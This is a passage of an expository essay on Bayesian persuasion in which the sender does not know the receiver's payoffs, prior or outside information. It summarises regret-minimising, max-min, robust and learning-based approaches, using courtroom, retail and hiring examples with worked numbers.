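*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who wants the receiver to say yes, for example to buy a product or convict a defendant. She can run any experiment and shares his prior, but she does not know his payoffs. Her regret is the rate of yeses she could have achieved knowing his payoffs, minus the rate she gets. She tries to minimize her worst-case regret, just as the receiver who chooses a quota tries to minimize his.

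With two states, the sender can keep her worst-case regret to 0.5. Suppose a shop sells a wine that is sweet with probability 0.3 and dry otherwise, and does not know which kind a customer likes. It offers a tasting that leaves him believing the wine is sweet with probability 0 or 0.6, each half the time. If he would buy at one or both of these beliefs, the shop makes a sale at least half the time, so its regret is at most 0.5. If he would buy at neither but can be persuaded at all, he must need a probability above 0.6. Even a shop that knew this could sell to him less than half the time, because 0.3/0.6 is one half, so the regret is still below 0.5.

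The guarantee almost disappears when there are many states. Suppose a product has 10,000 equally likely versions. For any customer, one is superb, 100 are unacceptable and the rest are slightly disappointing. A seller who knew the customer's tastes would reveal only whether the product was one of the unacceptable 100. The customer would buy 99 per cent of the time, because the chance of getting the superb version just makes up for the likely disappointment. A seller who does not know his tastes cannot group the versions this way. If her signal leaves only a few versions possible, it has probably ruled out the superb one, and if it leaves many, they probably include an unacceptable one. Babichenko and colleagues show that she makes a sale at most 1 per cent of the time, so her regret is at least 0.98. With n states, the lowest worst-case regret lies between 1 − 2/√n and 1 − 1/(4n²).

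### A sender who knows only the receiver's ranking

The sender does much better if she knows how the receiver ranks the states, even if she doesn't know how strongly he prefers one to another. Babichenko and colleagues prove that her worst-case regret is then at most 1/e (about 0.368), however many states there are.

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor knows that the judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent, but she doesn't know his standard of proof, s. Suppose her test incriminates a share p of all defendants, including all of the guilty and some of the innocent. The probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.3/p, so the judge convicts if p is at most m = 0.3/s. (If s is 0.3 or lower, he convicts everyone without evidence, and m is 1.) If the prosecutor knew m, she would set p equal to m, and the judge would convict that share of defendants.

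If she must pick a single test of this kind, she does best with one that incriminates half of all defendants. Her regret is 0.5 if the judge would have convicted everyone. It is nearly 0.5 if his standard is just above 0.6, because he then convicts nobody, while another test would have led him to convict almost half.

She can reduce this by grading the evidence:

1. She draws p at random between 1/e and 1, with probability density 1/p, so that stricter tests are more likely.
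2. She runs the test with that p and tells the judge which one it was.
3. Of 1,000 defendants, this procedure clears 368 and spreads the other 632 evenly along a scale from p = 0.368 to p = 1. The posterior probability of guilt falls along the scale from 0.815 to 0.3.
4. The judge convicts everyone whose p is at most m, which is a share m − 0.368 of defendants. An informed prosecutor would have got m, so the regret is 0.368.

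If the judge is so strict that m is below 0.368, he convicts nobody. The sender's regret is then only m, because m is the most she could have got from him.

| Judge's standard | Conviction rate if she knew it | Conviction rate with graded evidence | Her regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or lower | 100% | 63.2% | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 23.2% | 0.368 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 3.2% | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.333 |

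To see why she cannot do better, suppose that for every p from 1/e to 1, a fraction 1/(ep) of judges would accept a test that incriminates a share p. Any such test yields an average conviction rate of p × 1/(ep) = 1/e, and Babichenko and colleagues show that no other experiment does better. If she knew each judge's standard, she would average 2/e, which is again a difference of 1/e.

The bound is lower when the receiver's favourite state is likely. If that state's probability μ is above 1/e, the lowest worst-case regret is −μ ln μ, which is 0.31 when 60 per cent of defendants are guilty. The bound can be higher when quality has several dimensions. For example, a seller may know that every buyer prefers safer and faster cars, but not how they trade one off against the other. She can keep her regret to 0.75 by revealing only whether safety and speed are both above their medians, provided the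 two are independent, but the lowest worst-case regret can approach 1 if they are correlated.

Other criteria are less useful here. Max-min cannot rank the experiments, because the judge might never convict, so every experiment guarantees the prosecutor zero. The best competitive ratio is 1/(1 + ln(1/μ)), which is 45 per cent in the courtroom example but only 18 per cent if one defendant in a hundred is guilty, and it approaches zero as guilt becomes rarer. To get a good ratio, the prosecutor has to win the same share of possible convictions from the strictest judge as from the most lenient, whereas minimising regret lets her give up on the strictest judge because she had little to gain from him.

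The graded evidence gives a judge with a standard of 0.5 an expected payoff of 0.761, compared with 0.7 when the prosecutor knows his standard, because many of the defendants he convicts are much more likely to be guilty than innocent. A judge who requires more than 0.815 gets no useful information from the evidence.

### Does uncertainty make the sender more truthful?

Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, also study a sender who minimises regret, but she may be unsure of the receiver's prior and the true probability of each state, as well as the receiver's standard. They measure how often she "lies", meaning that she fails to reveal the bad state when it is true. In the courtroom, this is the share of innocent defendants whom her experiment does not clear.

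They find that a little uncertainty makes the prosecutor lie less, because she loses only a few convictions if she incriminates slightly too few innocent people, but loses them all if she incriminates slightly too many. As her uncertainty grows, she would have to give up more and more convictions by lenient judges to persuade the strictest ones. Eventually she stops trying to persuade the strictest judges and starts to lie more.

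The table applies the formulas in Parakhonyak and Sobolev's 2022 working paper to the courtroom. The judge's actual standard is 0.5 in every row.

| What she knows about his standard | Innocent people not cleared | Her worst-case regret | Conviction rate | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 42.9% | 0 | 60.0% | 0.700 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | 36.7% | 0.109 | 49.1% | 0.746 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 35.3% | 0.203 | 39.7% | 0.769 |
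| Nothing | 47.4% | 0.368 | 23.2% | 0.761 |

In the last row she lies more often than in the classical model, but the judge is still better off. Much of the extra incriminating evidence is too weak to persuade him, so it does him no harm. So the frequency of lies doesn't reliably indicate how much a receiver gains.

If the prosecutor also doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, her worst-case regret can rise to 0.567. Regret is highest when the probability of guilt is high and the judge is hard to persuade. But if she knows what share of innocent people he will tolerate, she has no regret, because her best experiment is the same whatever the true probability of guilt.

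Records of past verdicts can make even max-min useful. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), a prosecutor knows that the judge considers convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad, but she doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty. She sees only that the court convicts 40 per cent of them. If earlier prosecutors all sought as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted were guilty, so the prior is 20 per cent. If they all sought acquittals, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so the prior is 70 per cent.

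To maximise her guaranteed payoff, she assumes that 20 per cent of defendants are guilty and designs evidence that incriminates all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, the conviction rate is 47.5 per cent and the judge's payoff is 0.825. His payoff is higher than in the table because she designed the evidence for a more sceptical judge.

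### When the uncertainty is very small

A prosecutor who knows that the judge's standard lies between 0.49 and 0.51 can guarantee a 58.8 per cent conviction rate, close to the classical 60 per cent, by aiming for a posterior of 0.51. A judge with a standard of 0.5 then gains only 0.012.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, ask when tiny uncertainty about the receiver's payoffs has only a tiny effect. They find that this happens in the same cases whether the sender maximises her guaranteed payoff or minimises regret. These are also the cases in which the classical result still holds if the receiver stops breaking ties in the sender's favour. For almost all preferences, the result is robust in all these senses.

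They also describe an exception. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and she influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting referees. A long-term contract is worth 1 to her and a short-term one 0.1. When the recruiter is sure she is qualified, he slightly prefers one of the contracts, but she doesn't know which. If he prefers the long-term one, she can get 0.5 on average by revealing whether she is qualified, but if he prefers the short-term one, she can never get more than 0.1.

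The candidate's criterion now determines how much the recruiter learns. If she maximises her guaranteed payoff, she assumes she cannot get a long-term contract and mixes some bad news with the good, so that he is never more than 75 per cent sure she is qualified. This gives her the best chance of a short-term contract, but her regret is at least 0.4 if he would have offered a long-term one. If she reveals everything, her regret is less than 0.1 whether or not he would have offered one, so a candidate who minimises regret has to reveal nearly everything.

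### Fear of other evidence

A sender may know the receiver's preferences but worry that the receiver will get information from another source. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, propose a two-step rule. The sender first keeps only the experiments with the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever else the receiver learns. Among these, she picks the one that is best if her view of the receiver's other information is correct.

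In the paper's main example, half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. He gives the maximum sentence if a convicted defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants long sentences but fears a hostile witness who knows the truth. If sentences run from 2 to 10 years, her options are as follows.

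| What the prosecutor reveals | Average sentence, no witness | Average sentence, worst witness |
|---|---|---|
| Clears half of the innocent and groups everyone else together | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Whether the defendant is guilty, but not of what | 5 years | 3 years |
| Everything | 3 years | 3 years |

The experiment in the top row is best in the classical model, but it leaves the judge exactly at his threshold. A witness who occasionally proves a felony pushes the probability of guilt for everyone else just below 2/3, and the judge acquits them. The other two experiments have the same guarantee, so the prosecutor chooses the one that is better for her if no witness appears, which reveals guilt but not the type of crime.

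Under the same rule, the prosecutor in the original courtroom, with two states and two verdicts, reveals everything. Whenever she leaves the judge in doubt, a hostile witness can reduce her conviction rate below the 30 per cent that full revelation guarantees. The judge's payoff therefore rises from 0.7 to 1, even if no witness ever appears. In general, Dworczak and Pavan show that for every classical solution there is a robust one that is either more informative or cannot be ranked against it by informativeness.

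*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) identifies the principles behind the choices of a sender who fears that information might leak. She ranks pairs of an experiment and a menu of actions for the receiver, judging each pair by the worst information that might leak. The main new principle is that the leaks she fears depend on the experiment but not on the menu.

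Their model also shows that fear of leaks does not always lead to more disclosure. They assume that nothing leaks if the sender reveals nothing, as when the receiver can only check what she has told him. If 60 per cent of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts everyone by default, so the prosecutor stays silent. Under Dworczak and Pavan's rule, a witness could come forward even if the prosecutor stayed silent, so the prosecutor would reveal everything.

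A fact-checker who uncovers the truth with a fixed probability doesn't change the prosecutor's choice either. If the fact-checker succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the prosecutor's classical experiment still leads to conviction in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent under full revelation. The judge's payoff rises to 0.76, entirely because of the fact-checker.

A sender can use disclosure to keep something secret. In another of Kitano and Yanagita's examples, an app platform shares consumer data with a developer, and privacy law limits how much the developer may learn in total. The platform wants to hide which consumers are willing to pay high prices. It reveals harmless differences between the others until it reaches the limit, so the developer can then learn nothing about willingness to pay.

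### Learning about the receiver over many cases

So far the sender has chosen a single experiment, and her regret is how much worse it does than the best one she could have run against that receiver. If she meets him repeatedly, she can learn from his responses. Her cumulative regret is the total she loses over T rounds compared with a sender who knew from the start what she has to learn. A regret of 0.368 in every round would add up to 368 over 1,000 rounds. If she learns, the total can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that her average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

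*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) describes a shopping platform that knows its customers' preferences but not what they read on an independent review site. In each round, the platform commits to an experiment, observes the product's quality and then sees only whether the customer buys. It spends the early rounds varying the customer's posterior and recording where the customer's behaviour suddenly changes. From these changes it infers what the review site reveals, and it uses the resulting experiment in the remaining rounds. Under some regularity conditions, its cumulative regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on its average regret therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving that bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

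The result holds only if the review site behaves the same way throughout. Babichenko and colleagues contrast their work with that of Castiglioni and colleagues, who allow the receiver's type to change from round to round in the least favourable way. Castiglioni and colleagues compare the sender's performance with that of the best single experiment in hindsight, a weaker benchmark than the best experiment for each receiver.

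A simple version of this learning would eliminate the judge's gain from the prosecutor's uncertainty. Suppose he has no other evidence and she knows that his standard is between 0.3 and 1. She designs a test whose incriminating result leaves a posterior of 0.65, the middle of the range. If he convicts on that result, his standard is at most 0.65, and if he acquits, it is higher. If she keeps targeting the middle of the remaining range, then after seven incriminating results she knows his standard to within about half a percentage point. She can then run nearly her classical experiment, and his payoff falls back to about 0.7.

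### Why a receiver cannot use these results to discipline a sender

How much the judge gains by keeping his standard secret depends on how the prosecutor deals with uncertainty, which he does not control. If she minimises regret, he gets up to 0.769 in the examples above. If she maximises her guaranteed payoff and thinks he might never convict, every experiment, including no investigation, is equally good to her.

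The judge could also try to appear stricter than he is. If he convinced a prosecutor who can run any experiment that his standard was 0.8, she would incriminate only 37.5 per cent of defendants and his payoff would be 0.925. But he would then have to commit to acquitting people he thinks 79 per cent likely to be guilty, and the judge can't make such a commitment in the models of an uncertain sender. Appearing stricter can also leave him worse off if the prosecutor's options are limited. A match in the original forensic test leaves a posterior of 0.75, so if that was the best test she had, he would acquit everyone and get 0.7 instead of 0.84.

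Most importantly, these models mostly leave out senders whose aims the receiver doesn't know. A prosecutor whose bonus b for a conviction is below −1 investigates nothing when she faces a myopic judge. She still investigates nothing if she is unsure whether his standard is 0.4 or 0.6, because he acquits at the prior of 0.3 either way. But a quota would lead her to run her most useful experiment.
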